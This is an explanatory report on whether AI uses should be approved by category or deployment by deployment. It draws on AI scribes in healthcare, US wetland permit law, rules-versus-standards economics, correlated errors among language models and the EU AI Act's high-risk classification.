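# Approving Categories of AI Use Versus Approving Individual Deployments

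## What is approved, by whom, and what can go wrong

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), regulators that oversee it and organisations that use it must decide which uses to permit. Category approval permits in advance every use that fits a written description, without a review of each one. Individual approval permits one deployment, customer or model after someone reviews its details. Governments have long faced the same choice over activities such as filling in wetlands. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) calls the two forms general and specific permits.

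Most arrangements combine approval of categories with approval of individual deployments. A hospital that wants software to write up its patients' notes may rely on a national rule about all such software, a developer's decision to release the underlying model, and its own committee's review of the tool.

### Units of approval

The unit of approval is what a decision permits. It can be as broad as a class of uses or as narrow as a single deployment, which means a particular AI system used for a particular purpose, by particular people, in a particular place. Software that summarises patients' notes, for example, could be approved at any level in this range.

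In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Great Britain, settled the status of a broad class of AI tools. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool that summarises a consultation or drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record is not a medical device if a clinician reviews the text and the maker intends it only for paperwork. This is an exemption, not a permit, and hospitals still have duties under data protection and clinical safety rules. But under device law it works as category approval, because any product that fits the description can go on sale without the regulator examining it.

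An approval at the narrow end covers one summariser on one ward. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool at an academic hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic record system, built the tool on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The table places that tool at each level, from broad to narrow.

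| Unit of approval | What the decision permits | What the decision-maker has not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Class of uses | Any software that summarises notes for a clinician to check | Every particular tool |
| Model | GPT-4o, for anything the developer's terms allow | What vendors and hospitals will build with it |
| Customer | The hospital's access to a model or software service | Which departments will use it, and for what |
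| Product | Epic's summariser, with its standard prompt | The wards where doctors will use it |
| Single deployment | The summariser in neurology, with that ward's doctors, patients and records | Each summary it produces |

The level of approval affects what a reviewer sees. Clinicians blindly rated 292 pairs of summaries, and the software and the doctors received the same median total, 14 out of 15. The software's median score for correctness was 5 out of 5 in every department, but individual scores ranged from 2 to 5 in neurology and from 2.5 to 5 in emergency medicine, while all were 5 in dentistry. Someone approving the product on its hospital-wide median would have missed that spread. The departmental samples are small (27 letters in neurology and three in dentistry), so they are more a reason to look at individual wards than proof that the wards differ. The test also excluded editing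 by doctors, who must review and edit the drafts in routine use, so its conditions were close to those of the approved deployment but not the same.

A decision can be individual at one level and categorical at another. A developer that tests and releases one model makes an individual decision about that model, but it also permits a very large class of uses that nobody has reviewed. The release of GPT-4o allowed its use for Dutch discharge letters and for anything else that Epic and other customers chose to build.

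An individual approval can also widen later. Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, developed an AI tool for discharge summaries and has used it since August 2025. By March 2026 there were plans to offer it nationally, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The Royal College of GPs wanted an independent evaluation first, with real-world testing in varied settings, including high-pressure ones. That request makes sense if one trust's experience mainly shows how the tool works there.

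Even approving a single deployment means approving a category of uses. A surgery that allows an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, allows it for every kind of consultation held there. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, published as *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Among respondents, 48% were comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 23% when discussing domestic abuse. Healthwatch recommends that clinicians switch the tool off when a patient asks, which in effect means deciding at each consultation whether to use it.

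### Who decides, and on what information

A developer decides what to release and to whom. It knows how the model was built and how it performed in tests, but much less about where it will be used. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers could justify such decisions, narrows that gap by tying approval to a stated setting. The developer describes the whole system, including the software around the model, the people involved and the procedures they follow. It then proposes a specific deployment, such as access for 1,000 trial users through a chat console, and evaluators approve or refuse it. A general release has no comparably limited setting to describe. Developers face a similar decision about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release.

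A regulator decides whether a product may go on the market, usually through conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer shows that the product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A product's legal category depends largely on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider says it is meant. The MHRA reads that purpose from the instructions, labelling and advertising, so the manufacturer supplies most of the information used to classify its own product. This is self-classification, in which the developer or user of a system decides which legal or policy category it falls into. In Britain, certification by an outside body starts at class IIa, the second-lowest of four device classes. The makers of TORTUS, an AI scribe, declared it a class I device themselves, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report of discussions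 held in February 2026. The European Union's AI Act also attaches duties to risk categories.

The organisation that will use the system decides last, at an internal release gate, which a model or product must pass before more people may use it. The organisation knows its own staff and patients but may know little about the software. At Groningen, Epic chose the model and kept the exact prompt secret, and the research team could not change the model or the settings. For English hospitals, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* prescribes a clinical safety officer, a safety case with a log of hazards, and a data protection assessment. NHS England also keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, but a busy buyer could mistake the registry for an approval.

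Local approval can start with its own category decision. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital project that the ethics committee classed as a "practice study", which allowed live use without a formal clinical trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership then authorised the tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a fuller individual approval, in which the oversight body approves the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on and a named clinical owner.

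These decisions may not add up to a complete review. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on AI scribes and found none that covers the whole path from adoption to safe routine use. Checks on the supplier and the product reduce uncertainty about the product, but they do not establish what help a clinician needs in a given consultation to notice that the software has left something out. Some hospitals may fill the gap in practice, which Atiku did not study.

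### What can go wrong

An approval process can fail in five ways. A harmful use may be approved, or a harmless one refused or delayed. Many approved uses may together cause a harm that none would cause alone. What was approved may change afterward. Someone may also set up a system to fit a category with easier approval.

A harmful use gets through when an approval covers something that a fully informed reviewer would have refused. The harm can be mundane. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-written summary wrongly recorded that he had diabetes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found that two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. Such errors do not show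 whether approval was a mistake, because doctors also write inaccurate notes. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

Blocking or delaying a harmless use is harder to observe, since a tool that nobody deploys generates no incident reports. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), official British guidance in April 2025 said that scribes using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device" and would need registration. Fifteen months later, the MHRA put tools that only summarise outside device law. Either the earlier guidance burdened some makers without protecting anyone, or the newer rule lets through products that deserved a closer look. Determining which is true requires evidence about how the products affect patients.

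Some activities do little damage one at a time but a great deal when they are widespread. Biber and Ruhl discuss them in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, with greenhouse gas emissions as their main case. Participants in the MHRA's workshop similarly said that a low error rate measured before release can still put many patients at risk once a medical AI product is in wide use. If one summary in a thousand contains a serious error, a ward that produces twenty summaries a week would see about one such error a year and might reasonably call the tool safe. A health service that produces a million a week would see a thousand every week.

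Individual approval does not automatically catch this, because each reviewer sees only one ward's share. Shared errors make the problem worse. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label. If clinical products built on one model behave similarly, which Yorke did not test, hospitals comparing results could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

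Drift is any change after approval, whether to the system, its use or its surroundings, that makes the approval's description inaccurate.

A supplier can change the system by replacing the model or adding a feature. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells hospitals to secure contractual rights to manage such changes, including updates to the AI model. Hospitals can manage an update only if they can detect it, and Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they audited.

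The use drifts when people change how they work with an unchanged product. A doctor might instruct a summariser to suggest diagnoses, or might stop reading its drafts before signing them. The surroundings drift when the ward admits a different mix of patients or the record system starts sending the tool different notes.

The law deals best with changes to the system itself. A substantial modification is a change after approval large enough to require a new assessment, and a new feature may well qualify. But a system's use or surroundings can drift without anyone modifying the system. The MHRA does not treat misuse by users as, in itself, a new intended purpose, so a ward can move far from the approved use while the product's legal category stays the same. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare sees a wider mismatch, describing current approaches as designed largely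 for more static products that assessors can judge at a single point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

Category gaming means describing, designing or splitting a system so that it falls into a category with lighter review. It takes three forms.

Relabelling changes a system's description without changing the system. According to the MHRA, a scribe that only summarises is not a medical device, but an identical scribe is one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Relabelling is therefore tempting, because a maker can change a scribe's legal category by editing a brochure. To guard against this, the MHRA reads all the promotional material together and disregards a general disclaimer when medical claims appear elsewhere.

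Redesign changes the system itself, but the aim can be to escape a stricter category rather than to reduce risk. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought that software telling a user "You have this disease" would probably count as a medical device, and were less concerned about "You may have this disease". A developer could add "may" and leave patients about as likely to act on the answer. But a developer who adds a real review by a clinician to escape a stricter category has done what the rule was meant to encourage.

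Splitting means dividing one system or one large use into pieces that each qualify for the lighter treatment. A supplier could sell a summariser, a tool that suggests clinical codes and a tool that fills in medication lists as separate administrative products, though together they use a patient's words in ways that could affect the patient's care. The MHRA advises considering a product within its broader clinical workflow, which gives an assessor grounds to examine such tools together. A use can also be split over time into a series of trials. NHS England limits pilots to four months and forbids using them to bypass compliance. Such rules show that officials expect gaming, but not how common it is.

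Evidence on the two approaches comes from theory, legal texts, experiments, surveys, outcome records, audits, and case reports by AI companies and governments. Theory can identify the conditions that favour one approach but can't measure whether they hold. Legal texts establish what people may do, though practice often differs. Experiments allow fair comparisons in simplified settings, but their headline figures can still mislead. The configurations that Yorke compared all had accuracy between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. Surveys record what people prefer or believe, and outcome records include only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. Companies and governments that write case reports know their own decisions best, but they have reasons to present them well. Audits examine systems more directly, but their results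 depend on the auditor's standard. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to their AI reviewer, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%.

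## What theory predicts about general and case-by-case permission

Environmental lawyers and economists compared category approval with individual approval long before the question arose for AI. The lawyers studied permits for building in wetlands and rivers, while the economists asked when lawmakers should write a detailed rule in advance and when they should leave the details to a court. Both groups favour category approval for activities that are common and similar, and the lawyers add that each instance should do little harm. Critics doubt that the officials who write the categories will keep to those limits.

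### General and specific permits

Biber and Ruhl, two American law professors, define a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. General and specific permits differ in their default. Users may go ahead under a general permit unless the agency withdraws its approval, but they must wait for the agency's approval under a specific one.

The agency also does its work at different times under general and specific permits. Before issuing a general permit, it must establish whether the covered activities are likely to cause significant harm, consult the public and be ready to defend the permit in court. After that, users may have almost nothing to do. With specific permits, the agency at first only sets up a procedure. It then investigates each application, negotiates terms and issues a decision that opponents can challenge.

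A general permit leaves an agency more control than an exemption does, although users may not notice the difference. Under a general permit, the agency can attach conditions, demand information and select one project for closer review. It cannot require individual review of a project that meets the terms of an exemption. On that reasoning, the MHRA gave up more control over individual products by placing summarising tools outside device law than it would have by issuing a general permit for them.

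With specific permits, an agency learns from the applications who is doing what and where, and it can add them up to see how widespread an effect is. It can fit the terms to the place and the applicant, and it knows whom to inspect later. The public is also more likely to get a chance to comment. Under a general permit without a reporting requirement, the agency may not know who is relying on it.

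General permits save effort, which matters most to small firms, because much of the cost of an application is the same whatever the firm's size. They can also make regulation politically possible where people would not accept paperwork for something they do every day. Biber and Ruhl give the example of greenhouse gases in The Regulatory Review. The US Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that six million sources might need permits under the Clean Air Act. It tried to start with only the largest, and industry challenged the plan in court, partly betting that millions of applications would make the system break down.

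Biber and Ruhl count even the burden of a specific permit as a possible benefit, since it deters people from harmful activities that are worth little to them. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that a tax on the harm would do this better. A tax can rise with the harm, and the government keeps the money. The time applicants spend on forms is lost, and careful applicants may spend as much of it as careless ones.

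Biber and Ruhl base the initial choice of permit on how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies from one instance to the next. They recommend a general permit if both are low, a specific permit if both are high, and an intermediate form otherwise. An agency can depart from this starting point, for example to protect small businesses or because it doesn't need new information, but Biber and Ruhl advise against doing so for only one reason, especially if that reason is political resistance.

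An average can hide variation between wards, as the hospital-wide median did for the Groningen summariser. Where wards differ a lot, individual approval lets a reviewer accept a tool on one ward and refuse it on another.

It is less settled which kind of permit suits small harms that add up. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies, counts a large cumulative effect as a reason for specific permits. Biber and Ruhl, who served as consultants to the Conference, had written in The Regulatory Review that general permits are best suited to widespread small harms with a large total. The answer largely depends on what the general permit requires. A general permit that makes every user cut emissions lowers the total, whereas six million separate reviews might never happen. The total stays the same if the permit requires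 nothing of its users.

### How agencies can stretch a general permit

Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, replied that they did not dispute this theory but that agencies often abuse general permits in practice. They mainly criticized the Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps), the federal agency that controls building in American wetlands and rivers. By law, activities covered by one of its general permits must be similar in nature and have only minimal harmful effects, both separately and together.

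One example of a general permit is Nationwide Permit 13, which covers bulkheads, sea walls and other barriers against shoreline erosion. It applies mostly to barriers that are less than 500 feet long and about three feet wide and don't disturb wetlands. Officials can waive the limit on the amount of material if they conclude in writing that the effects will be minimal. But Congress never defined "minimal", so the agency that saves work by using the permit also decides how much damage it may cover.

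Sapp and colleagues see little to stop the Corps from drawing its permit categories too wide. General permits sharply reduce the resources it needs and help it avoid political trouble, while environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few of what were then 52 permits. Sapp and Lipscomb worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was suing over Permit 13 at the time, and one contested permit is not enough to establish how common abuse is. But any approver short of reviewers, including an AI company or a hospital, has a similar incentive to draw its categories too wide.

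Badly drawn categories can also push people towards the more harmful option. In 2017 the Corps introduced a permit for "living shorelines", engineered barriers that protect a coast and provide habitat. According to *A Wall Impervious to Facts*, a law review article, these are better for the environment than hard walls in many coastal areas, yet the new permit restricts them more tightly than Permit 13 restricts bulkheads. The article treats Permit 13 as an example of how general permits resist change once issued. The Corps has since renewed Permit 13 again, in its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026).

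Biber described a related problem in *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (Legal Planet, 2016). The Corps had used a general permit for small projects to approve an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long, which the Standing Rock Sioux and environmental groups opposed. It reasoned that it had authority only over the short stretches that crossed water, and each of those was small. This is the splitting described earlier, except that it resulted from the limits of the regulator's own jurisdiction. An AI regulator with power over medical devices but not over office software could divide products in the same way.

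### The economics of rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains why frequency matters. He defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court settles afterwards. For example, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide which those are.

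A rule that lists hazardous substances takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the substances first, but less work to apply, because businesses and courts only have to consult the list. Lawmakers draft the rule once, and it saves effort every time someone applies it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of fluids from dry cleaners and cars. Many small businesses handle these fluids and few could work out the dangers for themselves, so specifying disposal methods in advance is worthwhile. A study of a chemical that hardly anyone uses might never be used.

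Kaplow separates this question from how detailed the law should be. A rule can draw fine distinctions, and a court hearing a small dispute will not consider everything that might be relevant, so case-by-case judgment is not necessarily more refined, though people tend to assume it is. Similarly, an approval for the category of AI scribes could treat telephone consultations differently from in-person examinations, while a hospital committee with only an hour to review a deployment might check only that the supplier's paperwork is complete.

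The economics of rules and standards applies only partly to permits. Kaplow points out that licences differ because officials decide before the activity takes place, whether they decide by class or by case. Applicants do not have to guess what a court will say later, so it matters less that people find rules easier to obey. Officials still save effort by deciding a question once for a whole class.

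Economists see ways to game both rules fixed in advance and standards set later. Kaplow notes that detail published in advance can help people evade the law, as in taxation. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what firms do before it sets a standard, to infer how costly compliance would be. Large firms then choose their actions to influence the standard, which they cannot do with a rule that is already fixed. If these findings extend to AI, category approval is more vulnerable to applicants who describe their use to fit an approved category, while individual approval is more vulnerable to applicants large enough to shape the reviewer's expectations.

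### A break-even model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations combine. Suppose a share p of the uses that fit a category is harmful. Each harmful use does damage H, and each harmless use brings a benefit B.

Category approval lets all of them through. Individual approval adds a reviewer, who costs c per case, catches a share s of the harmful uses and wrongly rejects a share f of the harmless ones. Per case, the reviewer prevents harm worth psH on average. Against that stand the cost of the review and the benefits lost through wrong rejections, which average (1 − p)fB. Case review therefore pays when

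psH > c + (1 − p)fB.

Suppose 2% of the uses in a category are harmful and each does $500,000 of damage, while each harmless use is worth $20,000. Reviewing a case costs $5,000, and the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful uses but wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless ones. Review then prevents $7,000 of harm per case (0.02 × 0.7 × 500,000) and costs $6,960 (5,000 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 20,000). The two approaches are almost equally good, so small changes in these figures can determine which is better.

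| Situation | Harmful share, p | Detection rate, s | Harm prevented per case | Cost per case | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 70% | $7,000 | $6,960 | Review, barely |
| Gaming doubles the harmful share | 4% | 70% | $14,000 | $6,920 | Review |
| Reviewer is overloaded | 2% | 40% | $4,000 | $6,960 | Category |
| Gaming and overload together | 4% | 40% | $8,000 | $6,920 | Review, narrowly |

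Gaming strengthens the case for individual review because it brings uses into the category that do not belong there. The case is weaker when reviewers are overloaded, because each review is as much of a burden as before but catches fewer problems. Sending every use to the same few reviewers can itself cause the overload by leaving them less time for each, so a detection rate measured in a small trial may not hold when every use is reviewed.

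The model can also include Kaplow's drafting costs. Suppose writing the category rule costs $1 million more than setting up a review procedure. Spread over 100 uses, the difference adds $10,000 to the cost of approving each one by category, which makes individual approval clearly the better choice. Spread over 10,000 uses, it adds only $100 per use.

The model leaves out much of what Biber and Ruhl value in specific permits. Its reviewer can only accept or reject, whereas a real one might approve a scribe for routine appointments but exclude consultations about abuse. In the model, nobody learns from the applications, and the prospect of review doesn't lead anyone to improve a product or decide against a bad one. The model counts delay only if c includes it. It also assumes that every reviewer has the same detection rate, although experiments have found that reviewers can disagree about the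 same case.

The formula treats harm as a sum of money, whoever suffers it, which poorly describes deaths or irreparable damage. The people choosing the approach will also rarely know p or H accurately. In the starting case, a harmful share of 1.9% would favour approving the category and 2.1% would favour review, but no hospital could distinguish those shares using data from a few dozen deployments. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter, and in which direction, than for settling a close decision.

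The model also values each use separately and assumes that the total value is the sum of the parts, a limitation that better numbers would not fix.

### Harms that add up and failures that coincide

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each deploy an AI tool, and that each deployment independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure. The chance that none has a serious failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

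As with errors on a single ward, each reviewer could reasonably accept the risk, and so could the author of a category who considers only a typical deployment. To keep the chance of any failure at 5%, each deployment would need a risk of about one in 20,000, and nobody would arrive at that figure without knowing how many deployments there will be. Category approval has an advantage here because its author can set a limit for everyone at once, but the author has to estimate the number of users in advance and then count them.

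The calculation changes if all 1,000 hospitals use the same underlying model. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the only danger is a flaw in that model, and that there is a 0.1% chance the flaw exists and causes a failure at every hospital. The expected number of failures is still one. The chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%, but a failure would now affect all 1,000 hospitals. With independent failures, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

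The break-even formula gives the same answer whether hospitals' systems fail separately or together, because it uses only the average. Hospitals would not regard the two as equal. If one hospital has to switch off its system, others can take its patients, but they can't if all of them are in trouble on the same day. A single repair can remove a shared flaw everywhere, though a supplier's faulty update can spread just as quickly.

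Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised part of this problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more random errors. The same reasoning applies to approvals. A committee may be right that the most accurate model is best for its own hospital, but if every committee approves that model, the hospitals' errors will coincide.

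Buying from different suppliers may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

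Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and good recruiters would also have rejected them, so the whole gap cannot be counted as error.

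Shared errors can also weaken the review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It did so because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A hospital that uses an AI model to check an AI scribe may therefore be least likely to catch the errors that the two have in common.

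Correlation between AI models' failures is hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so even two forecasters guessing independently at around 50% would have strongly correlated errors. The figures therefore probably overstate how alike the models are.

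In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the result depended on which models they included. OpenAI's models alone seemed to show no unusual agreement, because the analysis treated every mistake they shared as a sign of a hard question. When Jo and colleagues added more varied models, the agreement reappeared. They could not determine which result was right.

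For someone approving deployments, the dispute matters mainly when choosing a remedy. If every scribe mishears the same rare drug name, the failures coincide whether the cause is similar training or a difficult word. But a second supplier helps if the models share a flaw that others lack, not if the task is hard for all of them.

### A general permission with triggers

An organisation can combine the two approaches by approving a category and naming triggers, which are features of a case that send it to a reviewer. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends considering such a hybrid when the arguments for general and specific permits are weak or conflict.

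The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has run a system of this kind for decades. Under some of its nationwide permits, builders who meet the conditions can start without telling anyone, while others require them to notify the local office first. An engineer there can accept the project, add conditions or require an individual permit. Regional officials can suspend a permit in their area, and they consider the combined effects of projects across a lake, a watershed or a county. In the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Corps, a notification took 55 days on average and a standard individual permit took 253.

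The Corps regards that difference as an incentive, because builders can save months by shrinking a project until it qualifies. A category should encourage such redesigns when they reduce the damage. But a project can also qualify because of how someone measures it, as the pipeline case shows.

Good triggers can greatly increase the net gain from review in the break-even model. If 20 of 1,000 uses are harmful and the other numbers stay at the starting point, reviewing every use yields a net gain of only $40,000. If triggers flag 100 uses, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones, reviewing only the flagged uses prevents $4.2 million of harm. The reviews cost $500,000 and wrong rejections cost $176,000, leaving a gain of about $3.5 million. The organisation could spend up to $3,500 on each of the 1,000 uses to collect the information for the triggers and still come out ahead.

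However, the mixed design would approve more of the 20 harmful uses than full review would, between 11 and 12 on average compared with six. It still does better overall because it requires 900 fewer reviews and wrongly rejects fewer harmless uses. If each harmful use did more than about $1.1 million of damage, reviewing the unflagged uses would also be worth the cost. A mixed design is therefore harder to defend where a single failure could be catastrophic.

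This approach depends on what the triggers detect. The easiest triggers to write are for high-stakes uses, such as using an AI scribe in consultations about domestic abuse. Others should catch uses that fit the approved description poorly, such as when a hospital uses a tool on children that was tested on adults. Detecting drift requires triggers that work after approval, for example when the model is updated or doctors stop editing its drafts. These triggers need information that users may not have, such as the version identifiers that Fox and colleagues could not get.

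Splitting, accumulation and shared flaws are harder to detect because they do not show up in a single application. A reviewer can spot splitting only by seeing all the tools one supplier sells for the same stretch of a patient's care. Spotting accumulation requires counting deployments and failures across many hospitals. A trigger for shared flaws needs a record of which model each product is built on, and it should prompt a check of every related deployment when one fails. Only a developer, regulator or other central body is likely to have this information, and only if the general permission requires users to report.

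People will also learn to avoid the triggers. If developers of harmful products discover what gets a product flagged, perhaps only one of the 100 flagged uses would be harmful, and reviewing them would lose $348,000. Checking random unflagged uses would show whether this is happening, but slowly. In the example with good triggers, a random sample of 50 unflagged uses would contain fewer than 0.5 harmful uses on average.

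An overloaded reviewer can undermine a mixed system without anyone noticing. In most cases, a builder who has notified the Corps may begin if the local office has not replied within 45 days. Some projects, including those that may affect endangered species or historic sites, need written permission. The default protects builders from indefinite delay, but it also lets projects proceed unreviewed when the office has a backlog. A hospital or AI company that copies the design would have to decide, for each trigger, whether a deployment may proceed if the reviewer does not reply in time.

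Agencies can't keep adding triggers and conditions to a general permit indefinitely. Biber and Ruhl warn that a court may at some point treat a general permit with enough case-specific review as an individual decision, which would require the procedures for individual decisions. They think it is hard to say where that point lies.

The nationwide permits also expire after at most five years, so the Corps must review each category again even without a trigger. This helps with slow changes that no single case reveals, if the agency is willing to change its mind. The current permits, including Permit 13, run until March 2031.

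## What the text of the EU AI Act permits

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by category. It bans a few practices, attaches duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, requires some other systems to disclose that AI is involved, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, usually decides which category applies.

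The text does not show how companies behave, and there is little behaviour to compare it with yet because the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Some of the categories are also unsettled. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on them but issued only a draft, on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. No final version could be found as of early December 2026.

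### Bans and regulated products

Classification begins with the nine banned practices listed in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. They include social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work. The newest ban, which took effect in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A hiring tool that falls under any of these bans is unlawful regardless of its safeguards.

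The Act rarely requires an outsider to approve an individual use of AI, but it does so in an exception to one of its bans. Police may not identify people in public from live camera footage, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person, and only where national law allows it. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets police start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

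Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product regulated by other EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples. If product law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment, the system is not high-risk under Article 6(1), so a manufacturer that puts its product in too low a class under product law may also escape the high-risk rules for AI.

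The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider intended. For example, software that makes a factory robot work faster would qualify if a fault could injure the operator.

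### Listed uses and the way out

Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Only the uses named within each area count. The Commission can add others after considering, among other things, how widely a type of system is used and what harm people have reported, so it can respond to harms that add up across many deployments.

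A system's classification can depend as much on who uses it as on the software itself. According to the European Commission's draft, a system that detects money laundering is not a high-risk law enforcement system when an accounting firm uses it to meet its own legal duties. It could become one if the police delegated the work to the firm.

Under the EU draft, a provider cannot keep a system off the high-risk list just by requiring a person to check its output. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status. In Britain, by contrast, human review helps to keep summarising tools outside medical device law.

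Article 6(3) allows a provider to declare a listed system not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
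| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking old benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The broader test that opens Article 6(3) is that the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the draft guidelines, providers should read the four conditions narrowly and with that test in mind, but a system that meets one condition needs no separate risk assessment, even if some risk remains. A provider therefore has to argue about the kind of task its system performs but does not have to measure the system's effect on people.

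A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In the draft's example, a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions might qualify under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

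A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasons before releasing the system and show them to an authority on request. The authority can reclassify the system, order changes and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The exemption otherwise removes all the high-risk duties for both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

### Who checks a high-risk system

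High-risk systems are legal, but the provider must first carry out a conformity assessment, which covers requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Who checks the system depends on its area of use.

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, providers may do this only if they have fully applied official European technical standards or, where the Commission has issued specifications, those specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a government. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that product law prescribes.

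The European standards organisations missed deadlines for the Act's standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. If those are not ready in time and the Commission does not write its own specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor, even if its system poses little risk. A shortage of assessors could then delay harmless systems or leave less time to examine harmful ones.

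The high-risk rules apply to the categories of AI system listed in Annex III. For each system in these categories, the provider must prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and keep both for ten years. These documents contain the kind of detail needed to approve a system individually, but in most areas nobody outside the company has to read them before the system goes on sale.

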